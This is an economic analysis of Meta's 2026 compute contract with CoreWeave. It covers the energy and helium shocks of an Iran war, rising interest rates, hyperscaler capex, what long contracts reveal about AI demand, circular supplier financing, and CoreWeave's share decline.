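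Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Taiwan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, which they have to import.

TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. Epoch AI calculates that this cost about $3 billion, under 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so it could pay ten times as much for power and still make money. Nvidia's margin is even larger, so it could help TSMC cover the cost. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies that closing the strait for a full year could raise European gas prices to almost four times their prewar level.

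These margins protect TSMC against expensive power but not against a blackout. Pan points out that Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and has less than two weeks of strategic gas reserves. Epoch AI responds that Taiwan would ration other customers first, and that the US government has strong reasons to ensure Taiwan gets gas. That seems right, but it is a political judgment and much less certain than the calculation of TSMC's power bill.

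The threat to helium supplies was more alarming. Chipmakers use helium for tasks such as cooling silicon wafers during etching and finding leaks, and nothing can replace it on an industrial scale. Qatar supplies about 30% of the world's high-purity helium as a byproduct of natural gas. Its Ras Laffan complex stopped operating on 2 March after Iranian attacks, and a major distributor said it couldn't deliver what it had promised. Moody's warned in April that the disruption threatened the chip supply behind roughly $650 billion of AI spending, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI economy runs on helium*.

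The same report gives good reasons not to panic about helium. The world produced about 184 million cubic meters in 2025 and used about 170 million. Losing 30% of production would leave about 129 million, or 41 million less than the world used that year. A storage cavern in Texas can hold more than 85 million, so if it was full when the war began, it could cover the gap for about two years. Transport is harder, since liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers.

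Chipmakers also didn't need most of the helium that was left. One estimate, which Epoch AI cites with some caution, is that they use 24% of the world's supply, about a third of what remained without Qatar. They earn far more from each liter than most other users and could outbid them, so the shortage was likely to fall on those users instead.

Spot prices for helium jumped 40–100%. But by late June, The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) concluded that the scare had been "overstated in the near term", because chipmakers had long-term contracts, stockpiles and recycling. The consultancy worried more about smaller chip factories in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have lower margins and fewer reserves. The South Korean memory makers had started the year with enough helium to last at least through June. The hyperscalers spent a record amount on equipment and buildings in the following quarter,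 which would have been difficult if the supply of AI chips had dried up.

### Planned projects outside the United States

The best example of a project that energy costs may have stopped is Stargate UK, a plan for data centers in north-east England. OpenAI paused it on 9 April, the day of the Meta announcement, and said it would go ahead when conditions such as "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Britain was especially exposed to the war because it relies on gas for much of its power, according to an International Monetary Fund assessment quoted in The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026).

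But the war may not have been the main reason OpenAI paused Stargate UK. OpenAI also objected to Britain's copyright rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before going public.

The project was also small, with 8,000 GPUs at first and possibly 31,000 later. At $1,000 per GPU a year, powering the first 8,000 would cost $8 million. British electricity costs more than that estimate assumes, and newer chips use more of it, but even $40 million would be a minor expense for a company that spent $34 billion in 2025. Energy prices can strongly affect whether OpenAI builds in England or Texas without much changing how many chips it buys in total. Epoch AI similarly suggested that the US might eventually absorb data centers that companies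 decide not to build in Europe or Asia, as long as it has enough sites with grid connections.

The war also put data centers in the Gulf in physical danger. Drone strikes in early March damaged three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Pan calls this the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, which OpenAI's partners were building. Its planned capacity was more than one gigawatt, with an eventual goal of five.

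That is a big project, but Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. The region accounts for about 2% of the world economy, and power in the Emirates costs more than in the US. Investors who now want safer sites are also likely to build elsewhere rather than give up on AI.

Epoch AI considered the Gulf's money more important to AI than its data centers. The sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and reported Gulf commitments to AI totaled as much as $300 billion. But actual Gulf investment was probably tens of billions of dollars a year, which hyperscalers could easily manage without, given that total AI investment might soon exceed $1 trillion.

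OpenAI and Anthropic have less room to absorb a shock, because both depend on outside investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. The two companies account for over half of the big cloud providers' backlogs, so a loss of Gulf funding could have hurt those providers too, if it left the two companies unable to pay them.

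By the autumn, though, the Gulf producers as a group were probably earning as much from crude as before the war. Before the war, they exported 15–16 million barrels a day at about $73, or roughly $1.1 billion a day. In November they exported 13 million a day at about $95, or $1.2 billion. Moving the oil had become much more expensive, and producers with pipelines around the strait did better than the rest. But the interruption in oil income did not last long, and a long one had been Epoch AI's main worry about Gulf funding.

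### Inflation and interest rates

The war could make borrowing more expensive for an American AI company even if the company avoided nearly all of these problems and its data centers' power bills stayed the same. Expensive oil raises the price of gasoline, diesel and anything that travels by truck. If inflation rises, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, may raise interest rates to bring it down, and companies then pay more to borrow.

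Interest rates did rise in 2026, though moderately. Before the war, investors had expected the Fed to cut rates that year, according to The Asia Group. Instead, the Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, to 3.75–4%. US inflation reached 3.7% that month, above the Fed's 2% target, and gasoline was 34.2% more expensive than a year earlier, according to *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady* (Pringle, 2026). The Fed left rates unchanged in October, although two voting members wanted another increase.

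The quarter point understates the war's effect because it leaves out the expected interest rate cuts that didn't happen. In *The Interest Rate Penalty From Trump's War With Iran*, Christian Weller estimated in June that the war had raised interest rates by half a percentage point and would cost American businesses outside finance $12.7 billion in 2026. Weller wrote for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes Trump, but his half-point estimate is plausible given the change in expectations.

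Half a percentage point of extra interest is a small expense for a hyperscaler. Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, and half a point on that is about $335 million a year, less than 0.2% of its planned capex.

CoreWeave is more sensitive to interest rates and power prices. In the model of the Meta contract, raising the interest rate from 6% to 6.5% cuts the cash left at the end of 2032 from about $0.46 billion to $0.24 billion. The 70% increase in power prices would have cut it by five times as much, but that increase happened in Europe and Asia, and CoreWeave's data centers are mostly in the US. The war therefore hurt CoreWeave more through higher interest rates than through power prices.

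According to *The Fed's battle against inflation risks turning into a forever war* (Ma, 2026), inflation in October was higher than economists had expected and was spreading beyond energy, and by November Fed officials were signaling further interest rate increases, perhaps including one of half a point. In September, the Fed had already moved the date when it expected to reach its 2% inflation target from 2028 to 2029.

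Ma also notes that the hyperscalers' own spending was adding to inflation. Some of the rise in interest rates therefore came from the AI boom rather than the war. The boom is partly raising its own borrowing costs, which matters more as companies run out of cash to fund it. The free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion for the 12 months to the end of September, according to Charles Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

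### What the hyperscalers did

Otto had expected possible cuts in the first half of the year, when the hyperscalers would report two sets of results. They raised their plans instead. Fitzgerald tracks the forecasts for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
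| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Much of the increase apparently came in the spring, when the energy shock was at its worst. Meta raised its spending range three weeks after the CoreWeave deal. By the end of June, The Asia Group estimated the hyperscalers' announced plans at about $725 billion, although its count may include other companies.

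Microsoft made the only cut in the autumn, of $5 billion, and attributed it to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but not because hyperscalers had cut their budgets over energy.

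The American economy also held up better than Otto feared. In October the EIA assumed growth of 2.1% for 2026, the same as in 2025. AI investment, which Otto thought the shock might cut, was a large part of the reason the economy could absorb it.

But bigger budgets don't necessarily buy more computing. Meta and Amazon both raised their forecasts partly because components had become more expensive. According to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, two portfolio managers at BlackRock, the investment company, wrote that prices for some microchips had risen 17-fold in a year because of booming demand rather than disrupted supply. The war also raised some costs. Aluminum, which the Gulf exports, was 20–30% more expensive in June than a year earlier, and pricier diesel made it more expensive to deliver everything to building sites. A supply shock like this can increase capital spending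 in dollars while reducing what the money buys.

Nobody can observe what the hyperscalers would have spent without the war, so it may have held them back a little. But other shortages were probably more important. The Asia Group cites an April Bloomberg report that companies would delay or cancel about half of the American data centers planned for 2026, mainly because transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to arrive.

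## What does a long-dated compute contract say about future demand for AI?

In its press release, CoreWeave called the Meta agreement a "clear signal" of the industry's accelerating demand for AI infrastructure. As a supplier, CoreWeave has an interest in saying this, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Meta has promised billions of dollars a year through 2032, and companies tend to think harder about the future when being wrong costs them money. However, Meta could have had several other reasons to sign, some of which would apply even if it thought demand for AI might well disappoint.

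### A promise costs more than a forecast

An executive who predicts enormous demand loses little if the prediction is wrong, so economists give more weight to costly signals, which are actions that would be too expensive for somebody who didn't believe the message. The Meta contract qualifies in principle, because Meta can leave only for cause. If Meta needed only half the capacity, it would waste $1.75 billion a year, or $10.5 billion over six years, and it couldn't rent out the spare machines without CoreWeave's approval.

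For Meta, though, $1.75 billion isn't much. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company reported $59.4 billion of advertising revenue for three months, so its advertisers pay that much in less than three days. The full bill of $3.5 billion a year is about 3% of the capex Meta was planning for 2026 when it signed. (Payments to CoreWeave aren't part of capex, so the percentage only gives a sense of scale.)

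A start-up that staked its existence on a similar contract would show much more conviction about future AI demand than Meta has, but CoreWeave would be less sure of getting paid. The customers most likely to pay are also the ones that can most easily absorb the loss if they buy too much compute.

Meta's total commitments are harder to dismiss. Its quarterly reports give a figure for contracts it can't cancel, most of them for outside cloud capacity, servers, network equipment and data centers. The table's March figure comes from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts. The June figure comes from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, and the September figure from Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

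| End of | Non-cancelable commitments | Increase during the quarter | Due in the rest of 2026 | Due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $237.7 billion | $107 billion | $42.3 billion | $47.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $349.3 billion | $112 billion | $53.5 billion | $81.7 billion |
| September 2026 | $454.5 billion | $105 billion | | |

Meta must have started the year with about $131 billion of these commitments, so the total more than tripled in nine months. It is now more than twice Meta's 2025 revenue. By the end of March, Meta had also signed $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, for data centers and some network infrastructure, with terms of up to 30 years. Meta could absorb the cost of an unnecessary $21 billion contract fairly easily, but commitments on this scale would be a very expensive mistake if it turned out not to need them.

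The filings don't show how much of the total is for renting from cloud companies. The CoreWeave order and the firm part of a deal with the neocloud Nebius can account for at most $33 billion of the $107 billion increase in the first quarter. The rest could be other cloud orders, servers for Meta's own buildings, or parts for its glasses and headsets. The CoreWeave order is less than 5% of what Meta had committed by September, so it adds little to what the total already shows about Meta's confidence.

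### Meta may mainly care about the first few years

In July, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts that the company's plans focused on having as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. She found usage further out harder to predict, and thought near-term capacity was generally worth more than long-term capacity. A contract that lasts until 2032 therefore may not be evidence that Meta expects strong demand in 2032.

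CoreWeave had its own reason to want a long contract, since its lenders rely on the customer's payments to be repaid. Meta may have agreed to pay for six years simply to get machines in 2027.

Suppose the capacity is worth $7 billion a year to Meta from 2027 to 2029 and nothing after that. Meta would get $21 billion of value for its $21 billion, and it would do slightly better than break even because it would get all the value in the first three years and make half the payments after that. A company could therefore sensibly sign the contract even if it expected to leave the machines idle for the last three years.

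At the end of June, about $214 billion of Meta's commitments, or 61%, were due in 2028 or later, years that Meta finds hard to predict. That suggests some confidence about the end of the decade. But a payment due in 2031 could also be the last installment on something Meta mostly wants in 2028, and the filings don't separate these cases.

### Illustration 1: how much should a buyer reserve if it fears a shortage?

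Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been fairly open about preferring too much computing power to too little, which would make part of any order insurance against a shortage. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he told analysts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). He said that in the very worst case, Meta would have "pre-built for a couple of years" and grow into the extra capacity, according to Briefly's *5 of the biggest takeaways from Meta's Q3 earnings call*.

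The following numbers are invented. A buyer has to reserve capacity before it knows how much it will need. Each unit it lacks costs four times as much as each unit that stands idle, because a shortage means delayed products and lost users. The buyer considers adding one more unit. If there is a probability *p* that demand won't reach that unit, adding it wastes 1 with probability *p* and saves 4 with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth adding as long as

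4 × (1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* < 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

So the buyer should reserve up to the 80th percentile of its forecast, the level that demand has an 80% chance of staying below. (Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many copies to stock.)

Suppose the buyer expects to need 100 units, and its forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. The 80th percentile is then about 125 units. If the buyer reserved that many, an average of 29 would be idle, but its expected total cost from idle and missing units would be about 42, compared with 60 if it reserved exactly 100.

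| Cost of a missing unit, compared with an idle one | Units reserved if the standard deviation is 30 | Units reserved if it is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 113 | 122 |
| 4 times | 125 | 142 |
| 9 times | 138 | 164 |

Expected demand is 100 units throughout the table. Reservations rise from 125 to 142 only because the buyer becomes less sure of demand, but an outsider might conclude that the buyer had become more optimistic. The outlook for AI is very uncertain, and that alone gives companies a reason to order more than they expect to use.

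Under the same rule, a buyer can also reserve less than it expects to need if its forecast is lopsided enough. A buyer that sees a 90% chance of needing 50 units and a 10% chance of needing 1,000 has an expected demand of 145, but with the same four-to-one costs it should reserve only 50. Some people's forecasts for AI are like this, with a small chance of an enormous boom. For most ordinary forecasts, though, the buyer reserves more than it expects to need.

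Nobody outside Meta knows its cost ratio. In April, Li told analysts on Meta's earnings call that the company had kept underestimating its computing needs even while adding capacity quickly. Managers with that experience probably consider shortages expensive, but they also have good reason to raise the forecast itself.

### Rivals, new chips and renting

Meta might also want to keep capacity from its competitors, but this order could hardly leave them short. Large buyers do sometimes ask for all of a supplier's capacity, as two of Amazon's customers did with its Graviton chips. Meta's order, though, comes to $3.5 billion a year, about half a percent of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

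The Nebius deal is better evidence against hoarding, because it lets other customers buy some of the capacity before Meta does, and a company trying to keep computing from its rivals wouldn't agree to that. Meta signed the deal, worth up to $27 billion over five years, in March 2026, about two weeks before the CoreWeave order. Nebius (2026) promised $12 billion of dedicated capacity starting in early 2027. Meta also committed to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity, but Nebius intends to offer that to its other customers first, and Meta has to buy only what they leave, as Reuters' *Nebius signs AI infrastructure deals with Meta worth up to $27 billion* (2026) also explains.

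Meta's first-quarter accounts include an obligation, on the same terms, to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years. Meta doesn't name the provider, but it is almost certainly Nebius.

This odd arrangement may be better evidence of Meta's view of the market than the CoreWeave order is. Meta will buy little of the capacity if demand for computing stays strong, because other customers will take it. But if demand collapses, Meta may have to buy all $15 billion of it, presumably at prices agreed in March 2026, even though computing will have become cheap. A company that expected a glut would want something valuable in return for that promise.

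Nebius wrote that Meta made the commitment "in connection with access to" its Vera Rubin systems, the new Nvidia machines that the CoreWeave order also includes. Getting these machines early matters a lot to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and could justify a high price even if Meta's total need for computing were growing slowly. In that case Meta would use the new machines and run its old ones less.

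Renting is attractive because it leaves CoreWeave with the old chips in 2033 and spreads the cost over several years. Spreading the cost has become more useful to Meta as its cash has run down. Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.8 billion in the second, and then to −$2.12 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The order probably adds to total demand for computing rather than replacing similar machines Meta would have bought, because Meta also raised its own capex forecast, and its long leases suggest that it isn't avoiding long commitments in general.

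### Illustration 2: how much should one contract change your mind?

Evidence counts only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Meta expects strong demand for its AI products. If Meta expects strong demand, it signs a contract like this one 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it still signs 60% of the time, for insurance, early chips or one of the other reasons. After seeing the contract, the outsider should calculate

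(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

The contract moves the outsider from 50% to 60%, which is a real change but a modest one. The result depends mostly on how often Meta would sign without expecting strong demand:

| Chance that Meta signs anyway | Probability of strong expectations after the contract |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |

The contract is a clear signal only if something like the bottom row is right. That seems hard to defend for an order that costs Meta so little relative to its income. It would be more defensible for the $454.5 billion as a whole, because a company is unlikely to spend twice its annual revenue on insurance alone.

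With the same numbers, news that Meta had decided against such a contract would have been more informative than the contract itself. A company that expects strong demand declines only 10% of the time, and one that doesn't declines 40% of the time, so the outsider's estimate of the chance that Meta expects strong demand would drop from 50% to 20%. While nearly every company is signing, an outsider learns little from one more contract and should pay more attention if a large customer stops signing.

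Adding up contracts, as analysts like to do, overstates the evidence because the contracts aren't independent. Four contracts, each as informative as the one in the example, would move the outsider from 50% to about 84% only if they were independent. Meta signed its Nebius and CoreWeave deals two weeks apart, with the same managers using the same forecast, so the second deal adds little new evidence. Different companies also read the same news, worry about the same shortage and watch what their competitors order, so if they are wrong, many of them will be wrong together.

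The contract is evidence of what Meta expects, and Meta can be wrong. If demand turns out strong 80% of the time when Meta expects strong demand and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the contract raises the probability of strong demand only from 55% to 60%. Li's remark about underestimating computing needs supports Meta's forecasts, but the company's record with the metaverse counts against them. Meta renamed itself in 2021 after this virtual world, where it expected people to spend much of their time. Reality Labs, the division responsible for it, had revenue of $431 million in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from glasses.

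### Whose demand does the contract show?

Meta is buying the computing for its own products, and no outside customer has agreed to pay for what the CoreWeave machines will produce. The order therefore shows what Meta thinks it can do with AI, but it doesn't show whether the public will pay for AI.

Meta will have to earn the money back mainly through advertising, which supplied about 98% of its revenue in the second quarter. There is some evidence that it can. Ad revenue grew 27% from a year earlier, and Li credited improvements to several AI models with raising conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) on Facebook by 15.7%. But Meta wants new inference capacity mainly for AI agents, which have less of a record of making money. In April, most businesses were still using Meta's business agents for free, and Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta didn't have a very precise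 plan for how each product would grow.

Meta needs only a small return to cover this one contract. Its apps have about 3.6 billion daily users, so $3.5 billion a year is about a dollar per user, or 1.5% of its advertising revenue at the second-quarter rate. AI could plausibly earn that much just by choosing better ads. Better ads are much less likely to cover the full $454.5 billion of commitments, which is about $126 per user.

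Unlike Meta, AWS rents most of its AI capacity to outside customers. Fortune (2026) described the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google as an "escape hatch" that Meta lacked, since those companies can rent their infrastructure to somebody else. Meta has since been planning to sell spare computing too. A contract signed by an AWS customer is more direct evidence of demand than Amazon's own plans, because somebody outside Amazon has agreed to pay.

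However, much of AWS's backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend partly on investors' money. Meta can pay from its advertising income even if its AI products fail. Meta's orders are therefore safer for the supplier, but they are weaker evidence of customer demand for AI than orders that the labs pay for with revenue from users.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

The money an AI lab spends on computing often comes partly from its suppliers. Suppose a lab collects $4 billion from its users, raises $10 billion from the companies that sell it chips and cloud services, and spends all $14 billion on computing. The suppliers report $14 billion of revenue, but users paid for less than a third of it. If the suppliers stop investing, they lose most of that revenue, unless the lab's users are paying much more by then or other investors step in.

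Such an arrangement can be legitimate. Investors have long funded young companies' growth before they earn much, and a chipmaker may understand an AI lab's prospects better than most. But an outsider sees the investment and the order as two independent signs of confidence when both come from the same source.

CoreWeave has a similar connection to Nvidia, which invested $2 billion in it in January 2026 and sells it the chips that account for a large part of its spending. Nvidia also announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before Nebius's deal with Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026). Nvidia's money helps these companies build more capacity and borrow more easily, so it probably increases supply. It doesn't explain why Meta wants the capacity or how Meta will pay for it, so the Meta contract is less circular than most as evidence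 of demand.

Orders from OpenAI and Anthropic are more doubtful evidence of future demand, because some of the companies that benefit from those orders also invest in the labs. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, which is expanding its use of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where its models run on Nvidia's systems. Amazon has invested in both labs and is also counting on their orders.

Nvidia has gone further with OpenAI. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with a data center campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will have 20-year leases and nearly all the equipment will be Nvidia's, according to remarks by Nvidia's finance chief in Jon Peddie Research. The guarantees take effect in stages as the buildings become ready. A 20-year lease is more than three times as long as Meta's contract with CoreWeave, but it is weaker evidence of demand than its length suggests.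 OpenAI would bear less of the loss if demand fell short, and the developer may have agreed mainly because of Nvidia's guarantee.

Hudson Labs lists $99 billion of Nvidia stakes in private companies, another $25 billion of promised investments, and $29 billion of agreements under which Nvidia buys cloud services. The investor Tomasz Tunguz thinks Nvidia is using its balance sheet to support weaker buyers. Tunguz (2026) points out that in the quarter to July, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter and its sales to everyone else grew 25%, while its customers' average time to pay rose from 45 days to 60.

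The 15 extra days customers take to pay give them about $16 billion of additional credit. That is about a sixth of Nvidia's $96 billion in quarterly revenue, so slower payment alone can't explain most of its sales. Tunguz's $581 billion "stack" includes Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers, which don't fund its customers. Nvidia's stakes have probably risen in value since it bought them, so it likely invested less than $99 billion in them. The circular part of demand is therefore large and growing, but smaller than the biggest totals suggest.

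### One workload in several backlogs

Adding up contracts can overstate demand, even when customers pay with their own money, because several contracts can cover the same computing. For example, a software company might pay an AI lab to answer its customers' questions. The lab might pay a cloud company to run its models, and the cloud company, if it is short of machines, might rent some from a neocloud.

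| Contract | Added to the supplier's backlog |
|---|---|
| Software company orders from the AI lab | $12 billion |
| AI lab orders from the cloud company | $10 billion |
| Cloud company orders from the neocloud | $7 billion |
| Total | $29 billion |

The software company is the only final customer, and it is paying $12 billion. Each backlog is correct on its own, but the total counts the same computing up to three times. (Economists avoid this problem when they measure GDP by counting only final sales, or only what each company adds.)

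CoreWeave's and Microsoft's backlogs surely overlap. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025 and also runs a large cloud business. When Microsoft uses machines rented from CoreWeave to serve its own customers, the same work can appear in both companies' backlogs. Neither company publishes enough detail for outsiders to calculate the overlap.

The Nebius deal can lead to a different kind of double counting. If Nebius sold $10 billion of the additional capacity to a start-up, Meta's obligation would shrink by about the same amount. Adding the start-up's $10 billion to the headline figure of $27 billion would give $37 billion, but the contracts would still total only about $27 billion. Meta avoids this in its accounts by listing the contingent part separately from its firm commitments, and journalists should have done the same in their headlines about the deal.

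This is only a small problem for Meta's CoreWeave order, because Meta is the last company in the chain. The $21 billion does appear in both CoreWeave's backlog and Meta's commitments, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

### The fiber contracts of 1999–2001

Skeptics often compare these contracts with the ones telecom companies signed around 2000 to sell long-term rights to fiber-optic capacity, often for 20 years or more. Investors took those contracts as proof that the internet needed all that cable, but many of the buyers were other telecom companies that hoped to resell the capacity. Some companies swapped similar amounts of capacity, and each recorded its sale as revenue and its purchase as an investment. Both appeared to be growing, although little or no net cash had changed hands. Equipment makers also lent money to their customers.

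Internet traffic did grow, roughly doubling every year, but some builders had planned for it to double every few months, and engineers were learning to send far more data through each fiber. Prices collapsed, much of the cable stayed unused for years, and Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt in January 2002. Long contracts didn't prevent this because so many of them were between companies betting on the same growth in traffic.

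Nvidia's dealings with its customers uncomfortably resemble that period. The Meta contract resembles it much less, because Meta intends to use the capacity itself and has a profitable business to pay for it. Chips also lose most of their value if they sit idle for five years, whereas unused fiber from 2001 was still useful when demand caught up years later. An AI glut might therefore end sooner than the fiber glut did, but leave owners with less.

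### Full data centers and old chips

People who think backlogs reflect real demand have a good reply to the fiber comparison, because companies are using the AI capacity they have. Much of the fiber went unused, but AWS has been selling its capacity as fast as it can install it. If companies were ordering mainly out of fear, we would expect to see idle machines by now.

Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing at "a significant premium" over what it had paid. When an analyst asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while considering offers for its own, he answered that there was nowhere near enough computing for all the demand. Meta has an interest in saying so, and he didn't name the bidders or their prices. But if the offers were genuine, Meta could probably have rented its machines to others at a profit that summer, which makes it hard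 to argue that it had bought too much by then.

The rental prices of old chips are useful evidence of demand because they don't depend on anyone's promises. The rent for an H100 fell by roughly 70% between late 2023 and April 2026, according to vesperosint's figures. That drop supports the skeptics less than it first seems to, because much better chips came out in that period and would have made the H100 cheaper even in a strong market.

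A better test is to compare the rental price with the cost of keeping the chip running. In a severe glut, owners would accept almost anything above that cost, because an idle machine earns nothing. Epoch AI estimates that the electricity for an H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, and staff, cooling and space add to that. In April 2026 the H100 was two generations behind Vera Rubin, but customers were still paying $2–3 an hour for it, roughly 20 times the price of the electricity, so there was no glut of computing that spring.

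However, full data centers and high rents show only that capacity is scarce now, not whether there will be too much in 2029, after the hyperscalers have finished what they are building. Companies laying fiber-optic cable in 1999 also had reasons to be confident, but they built more than their customers needed.

Optimists also point to how Meta divides its commitments. Li said in April that Meta could bring capacity online more slowly, or cut its spending in later years, if it needed less than it expected. A company with that much flexibility elsewhere would sensibly use a fixed contract like CoreWeave's for computing it was nearly certain to need. The $21 billion would then be a minimum, with Meta expecting to need much more. That is plausible for a single contract of this size, but less so as the fixed commitments grow by more than $100 billion a quarter.

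Renewals should eventually give clearer evidence of demand. CoreWeave's customer contracts last about five years on average, so many that it signed in the first AI boom will expire before the Meta deal does. A customer that renews a contract for old chips gets no early access to new ones, and once the shortage has eased, it will have little need to insure against it. The price it agrees to pay then will show fairly directly how much it values the computing.

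## Why did CoreWeave's shares and bonds fall later in 2026 while its orders grew?

CoreWeave's customers kept ordering after April. Its revenue backlog rose from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026. But its shares fell from $92 at the close on the day of the Meta announcement to $45.31 on the morning of 7 December, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026).

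Much of the decline came in two short periods. In July investors learned that Meta might have computing power to spare, and in October they began to doubt that CoreWeave could afford to build everything it had sold.

### Meta's plan to sell capacity

On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta was forming a business to sell excess computing power to outside customers. *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*, by Griffin and Wagner, cites unnamed sources who described two possible versions. Meta could run AI models in its own data centers and charge developers to use them, much as Amazon does with Bedrock. Or it could rent out the machines themselves, which would make one of CoreWeave's biggest customers a direct competitor.

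CoreWeave's shares closed 13.9% lower that day and those of Nebius, the other neocloud with a large Meta contract, fell 17%, while Meta's rose 8.8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). CoreWeave's shares had typically moved about 5% a day in the weeks before the April deal, so this drop is unlikely to be noise. Nebius's even larger fall suggests that investors were worried about neoclouds in general.

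The details of the business come from Bloomberg's sources, and Meta declined to comment on the story. But Zuckerberg told shareholders in May that selling capacity was "definitely on the table", and that companies asked Meta for it almost every week. He said Meta hadn't sold any yet because it thought it had a use for the machines, but that it could sell if it ever felt it had overbuilt. At the end of July he told analysts that Meta was still getting offers, at a premium to what it had paid.

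The news didn't change what Meta owes under the April order, since the contract doesn't let Meta leave if it finds it has bought too much. But CoreWeave's shareholders had to reconsider whether Meta would renew, and what CoreWeave could charge other customers if Meta's machines came onto the market. Meta could have a lot of capacity to offer. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, counted more than 5 gigawatts that Meta had contracted from outside suppliers in the first six months of the year. CoreWeave's data centers had about 1.7 gigawatts in total in November, according to the Austrian business magazine trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

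CoreWeave's contract with Meta gives CoreWeave little protection if Meta starts renting out computing capacity. Meta needs permission to rent out CoreWeave's machines, but it could move its own work onto them and rent out the machines in its own buildings.

### Too much capacity, or a planned surplus?

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took the plan as a sign that Meta's own AI models didn't have enough users to fill its data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought the talk of overcapacity was wrong. They expected Meta to buy computing power faster and its 2027 capital spending to be "shockingly high".

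Meta's behavior since then fits the SemiAnalysis view better, since a company that had just found it had too much computing capacity would more likely have stopped ordering. Meta's non-cancelable commitments grew by another $105 billion in the third quarter, which began on the day of the Bloomberg report. In October, Meta also raised the bottom of its capex range for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion.

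But Semafor's claim is narrower than a claim of a glut, and it could still be right. Meta might have a surplus because people don't use its models much, in which case its rivals would be short of machines and would pay well for Meta's. Or it might have a surplus because people use every company's models less than the industry expected, in which case everyone would be trying to sell at once.

The evidence from that summer suggests there was no general glut. Griffin and Wagner noted that SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, was already renting its Memphis data center to Anthropic and also had a deal with Google. In August Intrator said CoreWeave's prices for the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before, according to Fortune (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but falling rents would have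 been hard to hide for long from investors who read quarterly accounts, and CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue was 112% higher than a year earlier.

So the option to resell protects Meta if its own AI products fail, but not if demand for AI collapses generally. It also gives Meta a reason to order more. In the earlier illustration of a buyer who fears a shortage, being able to recover half the cost of each idle unit would raise the sensible order from 125 units to about 137. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May that the option was part of what made Meta confident about building so much.

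That makes the April contract somewhat weaker evidence of how much computing Meta needs for itself. It gives less reason to doubt total demand, because Meta's confidence in reselling depends on other companies wanting the machines.

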